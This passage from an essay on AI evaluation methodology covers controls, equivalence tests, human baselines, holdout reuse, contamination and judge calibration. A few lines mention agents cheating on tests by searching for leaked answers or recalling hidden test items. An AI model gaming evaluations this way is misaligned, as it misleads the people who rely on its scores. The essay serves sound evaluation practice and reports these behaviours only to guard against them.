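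An evaluator needs both kinds of control because a probe can pass one and fail the other. τ-bench came with reference solutions that could serve as an oracle, and they would have passed every task. But the do-nothing program would also have passed more than a third of the airline tasks.

### Random labels as a control

Interpretability researchers had a similar dispute some years earlier about classifiers they call probes. Such a classifier might predict whether a word is a noun or a verb, and researchers took high accuracy as evidence that the model's activations contain grammatical information. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that the classifier might instead have memorised which words are nouns.

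Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same type of classifier to predict these tags. Because the tags have nothing to do with grammar, the classifier can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. They subtracted accuracy on this control task from accuracy on the real grammar task and called the difference selectivity.

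A small neural network tagged parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, with 97.3 per cent accuracy, and a simpler linear classifier reached 97.2 per cent. On the random tags, the network reached 92.8 per cent and the linear classifier 71.2 per cent. The network's selectivity was therefore 4.5 points and the linear classifier's was 26.0, although their accuracy on the real task was almost the same. The control also reversed the ranking of two ELMo layers. The linear classifier was slightly more accurate on the first layer, by 97.2 to 96.6 per cent, but more selective on the second, by 31.4 to 26.0 points.

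Later work accepted the need for a baseline but questioned this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in the control task. This makes the control task fairly trivial and unlike language, and the best way to solve it is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case in which the control was misleading. A new method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but another experiment in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper's possible explanation is that the activations themselves help a classifier learn random tags, in which case accuracy on the control task does not come from the classifier alone.

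Researchers still use randomised controls. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses one with shuffled labels and another with random directions in the model's activations. It scales each comparison by the spread of that control's results, because the two controls differ more in spread than in average. Spread also matters for the fault-finding probe. A single description per program gave 15 per cent, but a slightly fuller description might have given 25. The team would have to try several descriptions to know how reliable the 55-point figure is.

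### A test with two nulls and two known losses

The most complete recent example of this approach is Kaplan (2026), *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, a single-author preprint dated 11 September. Kaplan measured how much quality a language model loses when developers make it cheaper to run, mainly testing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. The study used 220 prompts: 40 requests for explanations in English, 40 for explanations in Chinese, 60 for short Python functions, 40 arithmetic problems, and 40 hard mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated each answer individually on a scale from 1 to 7.

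For every prompt, Kaplan took two answers from the unmodified model and one from each modified version. A version's score is its rating minus the average of the two unmodified ratings, averaged over all prompts. With only one unmodified answer per prompt, an unusually weak one would make every modified version look better. In a pilot, such shared effects of the prompt accounted for half the variance of a version's score. With two unmodified answers, the share fell to 12 per cent.

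The two unmodified answers also provide the first null test, a control in which the true difference is zero. Both come from the same model with the same settings, so the expected difference between their ratings is zero even if the judge has odd preferences. A difference larger than noise would mean that the judging or the analysis treated the two sets differently. The judge rated the second set 0.05 points lower than the first, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.18 to +0.08.

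That null leaves out most of the code that runs the modified versions. The second null runs this code by using speculative decoding, in which a draft model that needs less compute proposes the next few tokens (words or parts of words) and the full model accepts or rejects each one. Under the strict rule, the full model accepts a token with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the full model and the draft model give the token. After a rejection, the full model draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is greater than q, with probability proportional to p − q.

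Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The draft model proposes A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, while the full model would produce each half the time. The full model accepts a proposed A with probability 0.5/0.8, so A appears in 50 per cent of cases. In the remaining 30 per cent where the draft model proposed A, the rule replaces it with B. Adding the 20 per cent where the draft model proposed B brings B to 50 per cent. The output has exactly the distribution the full model would have produced alone, whatever the draft model proposes.

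In the second null, the true effect on quality is provably zero, but the text still passes through the draft model, the batch checks, the stored intermediate results and the code for ending an answer. If the first null gives zero and the second doesn't, the fault must be in these components. On Qwen the second null gave +0.05. During development it had exposed two bugs that Kaplan would otherwise have mistaken for effects on quality. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Even when the draft model was identical to the full model, rounding differences caused 0.7 per cent of the proposed tokens to be rejected.

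A judge that gave every answer a 7 would pass both null tests, so Kaplan added two positive controls. Both are versions of the model that generate each token with only the first 15 of its 28 layers. One recomputes part of its stored results exactly after every 16 tokens, and the other never does. Before the run, Kaplan recorded predicted losses of 0.59 and 1.05 points, taken from earlier measurements.

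| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Role | Predicted change | Measured change | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second unmodified answer, compared with the first | Null test | 0 | −0.05 | −0.18 to +0.08 | Equivalent |
| Speculative decoding, strict rule | Null test | 0 | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | Equivalent |
| 15 layers, with recomputation | Positive control | −0.59 | −1.07 | −1.26 to −0.87 | Worse |
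| 15 layers, without recomputation | Positive control | −1.05 | −1.67 | −1.90 to −1.43 | Worse |
| Speculative decoding, lenient rule | Under test | | −0.02 | −0.14 to +0.10 | Equivalent |
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | Under test | | +0.01 | −0.10 to +0.12 | Equivalent |
| Weights stored in 3 bits | Under test | | −0.70 | −0.85 to −0.55 | Worse |

The probe detected both known losses and put them in the right order, but the measured losses were 1.8 and 1.6 times as large as predicted, and neither interval contains the prediction. Kaplan attributes the larger losses to two changes since the earlier measurements. The new run sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, and it added the hard problems. The results for each type of prompt especially support the second explanation. Without the hard problems, the average losses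 would have been about 0.74 and 1.30 points, much closer to the predictions.

The positive controls show that the probe can detect a large loss, but not that it measures the size of a loss correctly, because nobody had an accurate value for this mix of prompts. They also don't test its sensitivity to small losses, since the losses in both controls were several times larger than 0.3 points, the smallest difference that Kaplan considered important. A version with a known loss of about 0.3 points would have been a more demanding check.

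### Showing that a difference is negligible

The verdict "equivalent" in the table comes from an equivalence test with a bound of 0.3 points, which Kaplan fixed before the run. The test combines two one-sided tests, one for whether the version is worse by 0.3 points or more and one for whether it is better by 0.3 points or more. The version counts as equivalent only if both possibilities are rejected.

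With a 5 per cent error rate for each test, this is equivalent to checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −0.3 and +0.3. The interval is 90 per cent because each test leaves 5 per cent in one tail. For the 4-bit version, the interval runs from about −0.08 to +0.10, well inside the bounds.

A result can also pass an equivalence test while differing significantly from zero, as happened with Kaplan's second model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The strict version of speculative decoding should have no effect, but its measured effect on this model was −0.14 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.27 to −0.01. It passes the equivalence test because the whole 90 per cent interval is within 0.3 points of zero, but fails as a null test because the 95 per cent interval excludes zero.

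Chance could explain this. Kaplan ran two null tests on each of two models. If all four tests were sound and independent, the probability that at least one 95 per cent interval would exclude zero is about 19 per cent. Other details suggest a real fault. The deficit was concentrated in the hard problems, where it reached 0.46 points and the answers averaged 1,185 tokens, compared with 874 for the unmodified model. The lenient version, which uses the same code, showed almost the same deficit. The 4-bit model that served as the draft showed none when it ran alone, so the deficit is unlikely to come from an unusually good set of unmodified answers. To check whether rounding was responsible, Kaplan made the unmodified model its own draft model, but the interval from that run, −0.56 to +0.24, was too wide to tell. Kaplan reports the cause as unknown.

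The third possible outcome is that the data are too weak for either conclusion. In Kaplan's table, the interval for the 4-bit version on the 40 Chinese prompts runs from −0.42 to +0.10, so that case is undetermined. The abstract nevertheless describes the output as "statistically indistinguishable" from the original in Chinese at a resolution of 0.3 points. That claim needs more prompts under the preprint's own rule.

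Showing that two results are equivalent takes many items. Suppose the team runs its model twice on the 100 held-out items as a null test, gets 70 right both times, and finds that the two runs disagree on 24 items, 12 in each direction. The observed difference is zero, but its 90 per cent interval extends 8.1 points either way. To show that the runs are equivalent to within 5 points, the team would need about 260 items even if the scores tied exactly, and more once it allowed for clusters.

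Kaplan's controls also took up much of the run. Only three of the eight answers to each prompt came from versions whose effect was in question, and the other five served as references or controls. Any comparison needs at least one reference, so the controls added fewer than five answers per prompt, but the same money could have paid for more prompts. In return, Kaplan learned about two bugs. More prompts would have measured their effects more precisely without showing that bugs were the cause. Controls on existing items are also much cheaper than new items when experts have to write the items. For example, the description-only control doubles the number of answers in the fault-finding probe but needs no new programs.

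### People as the comparison

A score of 70 per cent may be impressive or poor depending on how people do on the same items. Unlike the controls above, which check that the evaluation works, a human baseline puts the score on a familiar scale. Human baselines are also easy to do badly. Suppose five programmers attempt the 100 items and score 45, 55, 60, 70 and 80 per cent. Their average is 62, eight points below the model. But five people are a small sample, and the 95 per cent interval for the average programmer runs from about 45 to 79 per cent, which includes the model's score. These results would not support a claim that the model beats programmers, however many items each of them answered.

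In a human baseline, the choice of people matters as much as their number. Specialists with an afternoon and a debugger would set a higher baseline than tired students with two minutes per item. A useful baseline therefore includes a description of who the people were, what they could use, how long they had and whether they had any reason to try hard.

To test whether an AI system helps people do something dangerous, evaluators use a comparison group as the baseline. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend at least three conditions: people without AI, the AI system alone, and people with AI. The people without AI should have web search and other ordinary tools. Otherwise they would do artificially badly, and evaluators would credit the AI system with information that anyone can look up. The AI-alone condition shows whether the people contributed anything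 or merely passed on the model's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found samples that were too small, missing control conditions, and methods too inconsistent to compare.

A randomised laboratory trial shows how much depends on the comparison group. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, including search engines, videos, textbooks and discussion forums. For this group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including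 the AI summaries in search results. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the group with internet only, so the trial gives no evidence that AI raised the completion rate. Without that comparison, the 5.2 per cent could support an alarming headline about novices making viruses with a chatbot's help. On cell culture, the task where AI seemed to help most, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. Most of that success was therefore possible with a search engine and YouTube, which both groups rated as their most helpful resource.

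The trial doesn't show that AI made no difference either. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without, a ratio of about 2.1. The observed rates were so low that one more success in the AI group would have made the two groups almost equal. The observed ratio was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the doubling that the trial was meant to detect. The interval does exclude a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues suggest as an example of the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. For these models and tasks, the result is therefore fairly reassuring about a fivefold increase but doesn't settle whether there was a twofold one.

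People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis that was not part of the original plan, a model fitted to all five tasks estimated the typical improvement at a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial had no group of trained laboratory workers to serve as a positive control by showing how many skilled people finish in eight weeks. Hong and colleagues think the tasks proved harder for novices than their experts and pilot tests had suggested. The trial used language models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate for the most capable systems.

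### When the comparison decides the answer

The same trial shows how a small change in the comparison can change a conclusion. In cell culture, the difference between the groups was not significant when everyone assigned to them was included (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 79.7 per cent succeeded with AI and 62.5 per cent without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But because the second analysis leaves out those who dropped out, chance alone no longer determines who is in each group. Whether someone keeps attending may depend on how well the work is going, which may depend on whether they have AI. Hong and colleagues treated the comparison of the full groups as the main analysis.

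Critics can fairly object that evaluators can determine the result by choosing the control. The model's score on the fault-finding probe is 65 points higher than random guessing, 55 points higher than its score when given only a description of the program, and 8 points higher than the score of five particular programmers. If the team had written descriptions detailed enough to amount to the program in plain English, the description-only score might have been 50, and the gain from the code only 20. These comparisons are all legitimate, but each supports a different claim.

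Pre-registration reduces this freedom, but it does not make a weak comparison good. Reporting the raw result of every condition, not just the difference, at least lets readers make another comparison. Effort is a reasonable objection mainly to human baselines. The trial by Hong and colleagues took more than 20,000 hours of participants' time. A do-nothing agent or a set of known correct answers takes an afternoon to set up, so leaving those out is hard to justify.

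An evaluation can pass all of these controls and still be flawed. Suppose the 100 programs and their planted faults were in the model's training data. Two runs of the same model would still agree, a program that does nothing would still fail, and the correct answers would still pass. The description-only run might expose the problem if the model could recall an answer from the description. But a model that has to see the code before it recalls the answer would still score about 15 per cent on that run, and the other 55 points of its score on the full task would come from memory.

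## The view that only unseen test items count

Since controls can miss memorised answers, some evaluators check for two kinds of leakage before they accept a score. Contamination occurs when the model was trained on test items. Tuning leakage occurs when evaluators adjust their prompts, tools or marking rules on the same items they use for the reported score.

Training on test items and tuning prompts on them are problems that need different remedies. If the model had trained on all 400 items, its scores on the tuning and held-out sets would both be too high, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. Newly written items solve that problem, but a team that tries many prompts on them will still fit the prompt to those items.

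### Why repeated looks inflate a score

Suppose the team tries 20 prompts on the 100 held-out items and reports the highest score, and that every prompt would score 70 per cent over the whole population of items. Any one score has a standard error of 4.6 points. Suppose half of that variance comes from the choice of items, which moves all 20 scores together. The other half varies from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the team would report about 76 per cent for a prompt whose true score is 70.

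If the team had fixed the 20 prompts in advance, it could correct for having picked the best one. But evaluators usually write each prompt after seeing how the previous ones did. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that the standard corrections do not cover such adaptive choices. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes the effect in machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit models and see their scores on the same hidden data. Once a team changes its model because of a score, the model depends on the hidden data. The team's place on the leaderboard can then keep improving while the model's true performance stays the same.

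Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this on random data. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout set. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. No classifier can have a true accuracy above 50 per cent on such data, but this one scored over 63 per cent on the holdout set.

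A short calculation accounts for that figure. With 10,000 points per set, the correlation between a meaningless attribute and the label has a standard deviation of 0.01. By chance, about 500 of the 10,000 attributes have correlations that exceed 0.01 in size and have the same sign in both sets. Their average correlation in each set is about 0.015. Each of these attributes is nearly useless alone, but together the 500 give a signal of 7.6 against noise of √500, or 22.4. The signal is therefore about a third of a standard deviation, which is enough to classify 63 per cent of the holdout points correctly, even though the analyst had used the holdout set only to check attributes one at a time.

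### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst query the holdout set without seeing it directly. The analyst can study the training set freely. In a probe, the tuning set would be the training set, and a query might ask how well a certain prompt scores. The algorithm scores the prompt on both sets. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus some random noise, it returns the tuning score. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering queries.

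If a prompt scores 74 per cent on the tuning items and 72 on the held-out items, the team gets back 74 and learns only that the two scores are close. If a second prompt scores 85 and 72, the team gets back roughly 72, which shows that it has overfitted the prompt. The team also loses one unit of its budget.

The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, meaning that replacing any single held-out item would barely change the probabilities of the algorithm's answers. The team therefore learns almost nothing about individual items and cannot fit a prompt to their quirks, whatever strategy it follows. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of held-out items, provided that the number revealing overfitting grows no faster than roughly the square of the number of items. On the random data, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes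 carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The method has two drawbacks. An answer can be wrong by about as much as the threshold, and the formal guarantee requires far more items than evaluators have. Suppose a team wants 100 answers that are all within 10 points of the truth, with 95 per cent probability. For this, the main theorem gives a sample size of more than a million held-out items, even with the smallest budget. The method worked well in experiments by Dwork and colleagues, which used looser settings but still had 10,000 holdout points.

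Hardt thinks forbidding analysts to adapt their plans as they go is too restrictive in most cases. For a probe with 100 held-out items, though, it is simpler and more practical to let the team adapt freely on other items and use these 100 only once.

### The three-way split

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the reported items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into three non-overlapping sets. Evaluators use an exploratory set of 2 to 5 items to experiment by hand and read the answers closely. They try out prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the items. They use the final evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 per cent, only for the reported result, and should not look at it during tuning. The example follows this pattern with 5, 295 and 100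 items.

For details, the Network refers to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The protocol shows why so many items should be used for tuning. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as training with five to twenty times more compute would have. The institute's checklist includes avoiding data leakage and running a pilot study, and its researchers report failed attempts as well as successful ones.

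The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. With 10,000 items, 300 might be enough to choose between prompts, but the recommended split would assign at least 7,000 to tuning. With 40 items, no percentage works well. The final set would have about ten items, and its confidence interval would be too wide for most purposes.

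Even a careful team may discover a fault when it runs the held-out items. If the provider's server crashed on four of them, the team can safely rerun those four, because the crash had nothing to do with the model's ability. If the model misunderstood the instructions on four items, a better prompt would probably raise the score, but writing one in response to those failures would mean tuning on the held-out items. The team should instead report the original result or write new items. The same problem arises when the next model comes out. By then the team has read the transcripts and knows which items caused trouble, so the set is no longer unseen for tuning.

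### Why the split must follow the source programs

The five versions of each program in the example share nearly all their code. If the team had drawn its 100 held-out items at random from the 400, on average more than 99 of them would have been versions of the same program as at least one of the remaining 300.

A sibling of the test item can reveal the answer if it appears in the prompt. Suppose the prompt includes a worked example from the tuning set with the faulty line marked, and the test item is another version of the same program. The two versions differ in two lines. One is the line marked in the example, so the other must be the fault in the test item, and the model can find it by comparing the two versions without understanding the program.

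The team can also leak information without noticing. Suppose it sees during tuning that the model misreads a program that stores dates in an unusual order, and adds a sentence about date formats to the prompt. This helps with all five versions of that program but with few others. After many such changes, the prompt might score 78 per cent on programs the team had tuned on and 70 per cent on new ones. A random split of items would give a score of about 78, while a split by program would give 70, the better estimate of how the model would do on new code.

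Shared sources matter for contamination too. The planted faults may be new, but if the team copied the working programs from a public website, the model may have trained on the originals. It could then find a fault by comparing the program with the version it memorized. The team therefore needs to know the history of both the programs and the items.

### How much contamination changes scores

One way to measure contamination is to write new items that resemble the old ones and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this by comparing scores on GSM8k, a public set of arithmetic problems, with scores on a new set called GSM1k. With the same prompt and marking, Yi-6B-Chat, a small model from 01.AI, scored 43.7 per cent on the old problems and 35.7 per cent on the new ones. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 75.2 and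 69.0 per cent. These gaps, 4.1 and 3.5 standard errors wide, are too large to be chance. They do not prove contamination by themselves, because the new problems may be slightly harder.

A second model that was not trained on the test questions can help show how much of a drop in score on new questions comes from difficulty and how much from memorisation. *CoEval* (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 200 public science questions until it had memorised them. The model then scored 100 per cent on those questions and 74 per cent on 100 newly generated ones, a drop of 26 points. GPT-4o-mini, which did not have this training, fell 3.5 points, from 84.5 to 81 per cent. Harder questions may therefore explain about 3.5 points of the small model's drop, and memorisation explains most of the drop.

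*CoEval* describes GPT-4o-mini as clean but assumes that current models have seen the public dataset that the 200 questions came from, so part of the 3.5 points may also come from memorization. The ranking on the new questions is also less certain than it looks, because the 7-point gap has a margin of error of about 11.5 points without pairing.

That experiment shows what deliberate memorisation can do but doesn't measure how common it is. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy, 2026) looked for contamination in 513 MMLU questions by comparing wording. This method classed 13.8 per cent of them as contaminated and estimated that this raised accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the category. In philosophy the share was 66.7 per cent, but the sample averaged only nine questions per subject, so that figure may mean six questions out of nine. Matching text also can't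 prove that a particular model learned a question, since the developers of closed models don't publish their training data.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each model's answers to original questions with its answers to paraphrases of them. A paraphrase requires the same skill, so a model that does better on the original wording has probably seen it. To calibrate the method, the study used 74 versions of Llama 2 with known training histories. Some had trained on the original test questions, some on paraphrases of them, and a control group only on questions intended for training. Among 47 public models, contamination was largely uniform, raising scores but rarely changing the ranking. The method could detect the exceptions.

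A model that had trained on paraphrases might do equally well on both wordings, so the comparison would not detect it. The study's data also include newly generated, previously unpublished questions of the same kind, which could reveal such training.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which appeared two months later, is less reassuring. It covers 20 benchmarks and includes base models, which have not had the training that turns them into assistants. Some of these base models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

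The choice of correction may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose the model in the example had memorised 20 of the 100 items and got all of them right, along with 56 of the other 80. Its raw score would be 76 per cent. If the team dropped the leaked items, the score would be 56 out of 80, or 70 per cent. If the team kept them but gave no credit, the score would be 56 per cent, as if the model could not have solved any of the 20 on its own. A ranking based on the second correction therefore partly reflects how many items each model had memorised. However, a finding that rankings rarely change is of little use to someone making a decision about a model whose rank does change.

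The need for unseen items also depends on whether the claim is about a ranking or a level. If contamination adds five points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same, but several models may cross a threshold a developer set for a safety decision. Public items may therefore be good enough for choosing the better of two models but poor evidence that either has reached a certain level.

### Checking one's own items

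Evaluators can check test items for contamination before relying on them, most simply by searching for shared strings of words. *CoEval* compared 400 generated items with 491 items from five public benchmarks and found no 13-word sequence in common. This rules out direct copying from those 491 items, but not paraphrasing or copying from other sources.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses another check, in which a model has to fill in a hidden part of an item that it could not deduce from the rest, such as one of the answer options. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed the hidden part correctly substantially less often for newly generated items than for items from existing benchmarks. They still guessed correctly on some new items, perhaps because the answer options followed a pattern. A correct guess therefore does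 not prove that a model memorized the item, and evaluators need new items as a baseline.

The team in the example could remove a comment or an oddly named variable from each program and ask the model to restore it. If the model succeeded far more often than it did on programs written last week, the team should suspect that the model had seen the originals.

### How evaluators run private sets

Checks of this kind can detect contamination but not remove it, and the risk grows as a public test ages. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, therefore keeps its items private and publishes only a leaderboard and a few examples that are not in the live test. It also lists remedies others have proposed, including encrypting test data and asking providers to guarantee they will not train on it.

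ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation that tests abstract reasoning, uses several levels of secrecy for its tasks. Anyone can practise on the public tasks. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which is unpublished but has to pass through the servers of the companies that run the models. It uses a fully private set for its competition, where entries run without internet access. The verified scores for ARC-AGI-3, its 2026 test, come from the semi-private set.

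NIST's programme for testing on blind data, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), separates the people who own the data from those who own the models. According to NIST (2026), data providers submit a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access. Model providers submit models, NIST runs them on the data, and both sides get the results. NIST plans to publish every score with a measure of uncertainty and eventually to offer hundreds of tests.

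The programme is still small. It started with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. All three tests combine images with text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons), 10,000 on checking variants in the human genome, and 3,000 on recognising public safety events.

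NIST treats both data and models as controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for sensitive but unclassified material. NIST's *FAQs* also caution against expecting a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks, because there are so few datasets. Keeping test data private prevents memorisation, but it does not make three tasks representative of other tasks.

### The case for open items

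When a test is private, readers have to trust whoever keeps it. Supporters of open items argue that outsiders can find errors in a public test and reproduce its results. Zhu and colleagues found the faults in τ-bench described in the previous section because they could run their own programs on its tasks. *M-GATE* acknowledges that keeping its test set private makes its results somewhat harder to reproduce.

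Critics of private tests can point to FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI developed and keeps mostly private. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued corrections for errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Not every error changes the right answer, but one that does can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. Few outsiders had been able to check the problems before then. Publishing them might have revealed the errors sooner, but it would also have made it easy to train models on them.

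The other example concerns access to the test items. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath for its o3 model. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that it was keeping a separate set that OpenAI could not see. It also conceded that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Critics had a reasonable complaint even without showing that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because a developer that can read the items can also choose prompts and settings that suit them, which its competitors cannot do.

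Evaluators can get some of the advantages of both approaches. They can publish a sample of items along with the code, let independent reviewers check the rest under a confidentiality agreement, and release the whole set when they retire it. For the fault-finding probe, the team could publish the 300 items it used for exploration and tuning, since they play no part in the reported score. Outsiders could then look for badly planted faults, and the team could check the other 100 items for the same types of error. Before publishing, the team would have to make sure that the published programs did not reveal anything about the held-out ones.

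### Leakage through the test itself

A private item is no longer entirely private once an evaluator sends it to a model on someone else's server. The provider may log the request and later train on it. The request contains the question without the answer, but the provider could have experts or a stronger model solve it, or could write similar questions. A contract that forbids storage and training reduces this risk, but the evaluator usually can't verify that the provider has complied.

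The leak is more serious if the scorer also runs on a provider's server, because each request to it must include the correct line along with the item. The team can avoid this by running a scorer with public weights on its own machines, though that scorer may be less capable.

An agent with internet access can leak test items by pasting them into a search engine, and can find leaked answers by searching for them. The Network advises evaluators to disable internet access when the task doesn't need it, isolate the test environment carefully, and use language models to scan transcripts for signs of cheating. These measures do not address what a model already remembers, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports signs that agents recall tests hidden from them.

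Because some leakage is hard to avoid, evaluators also replace items, which makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose last year's model scored 70 per cent on the old items and this year's model scores 74 on new ones. This year's model may be better, or the new items may be easier. The team could rerun last year's model on the new items. If it scores 66, the improvement on the same test is 8 points rather than 4. The drop from 70 to 66 could mean that the new items are harder or that the older model had seen some of the old ones, but the team doesn't have to know which to compare the two models on the new set. The team does need access to last year's model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

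Alternatively, the team could keep some items in every edition so that it can compare results across editions. Those items are the most likely to leak, because the team sends them to every model it tests.

### What reports should disclose

Readers can judge leakage only if evaluators explain how they handled the items. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) drew on a review of 52 papers to create a framework for such reports. It covers designing, preparing, running, maintaining and publishing an evaluation. The preparation part includes how evaluators split and held out their data, and what they did about contamination and attempts to game the test. Reuel and colleagues also built a tool that collects published information about models and benchmarks and shows readers what is missing.

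The analysis covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Where both a developer and an outside party had reported the same combination, the outside parties had provided 16.6 per cent of these settings and the developers none. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases.

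Some of these differences may come from the choice of items. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a report that GPT-5 scored 99.4 per cent on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, but the score came from the advanced part of MATH-500, a smaller version of the test. Their system therefore records the exact subset and metric behind every score.

A filled-in field may contain false information. A tool that reads published documents also cannot show how often a team looked at its held-out items, because teams rarely publish that. Reuel and colleagues leave such decisions to separate records, such as the pre-registration that Carro and colleagues recommend. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* asks developers to routinely report how they removed test items from their training data, and calls for scores that account for contamination.

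A useful disclosure for the fault-finding probe would fit in a paragraph. The team would give the sizes of the three sets and state that it split them by program. It would also report where the programs came from, when it planted the faults, who had seen the held-out items, which companies' servers had processed them, and how many times it had run them. If the team had run the held-out items 20 times, readers should treat the reported 70 per cent as a tuning score.

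## The view that the scorer must be calibrated first

People who hold this view measure the scorer's errors before they interpret anything else, because confidence intervals, controls and comparisons between models are all based on its marks. Later calculations cannot show which marks are wrong, and keeping test items unseen does not correct these errors.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a simulation to show how badly a confidence interval can fail without this step. Their simulated judge accepted 90 per cent of right answers but also 30 per cent of wrong ones. They generated 10,000 tests of 1,000 answers at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. The ordinary 95 per cent interval almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels where the two kinds of error roughly cancelled out.

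### Sensitivity, specificity and the correction

Two rates describe the errors of a scorer that marks each answer right or wrong. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it marks right, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it marks wrong. A scorer that marks every answer right has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

Suppose the scorer in the fault-finding probe has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. It then accepts 95 per cent of the right answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. If the model's true accuracy is θ, the scorer should accept this share of all answers:

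observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed 70 per cent, this gives 0.50/0.75, or 66.7 per cent. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models that act as judges.

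With these rates, the raw score is too high for models whose true accuracy is below 80 per cent and too low for those above it. A model that never found a fault would still score 20 per cent, which is a serious problem in tests of dangerous capabilities, where developers hope for a score near zero. The scorer also shrinks differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7.5.

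The same idea works for scorers that give partial credit. For each grade an answer might deserve, the evaluator estimates how often the scorer gives each possible grade, then puts these rates in a matrix and inverts it. Lee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated papers with six possible grades, from strong reject to strong accept. The simulated judge favoured the middle grades and gave about 312 papers a weak accept when only 250 deserved it. The correction, using 200 labelled papers, brought the estimate to about 265. Each extra grade adds more rates to estimate, so rare grades may need merging.

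### How labels affect the margin of error

The team doesn't know the scorer's error rates and has to estimate them. Suppose people label a separate set of answers until they have 50 right ones and 50 wrong ones, and the estimates come out at the round figures above. The variance of the corrected score is then approximately:

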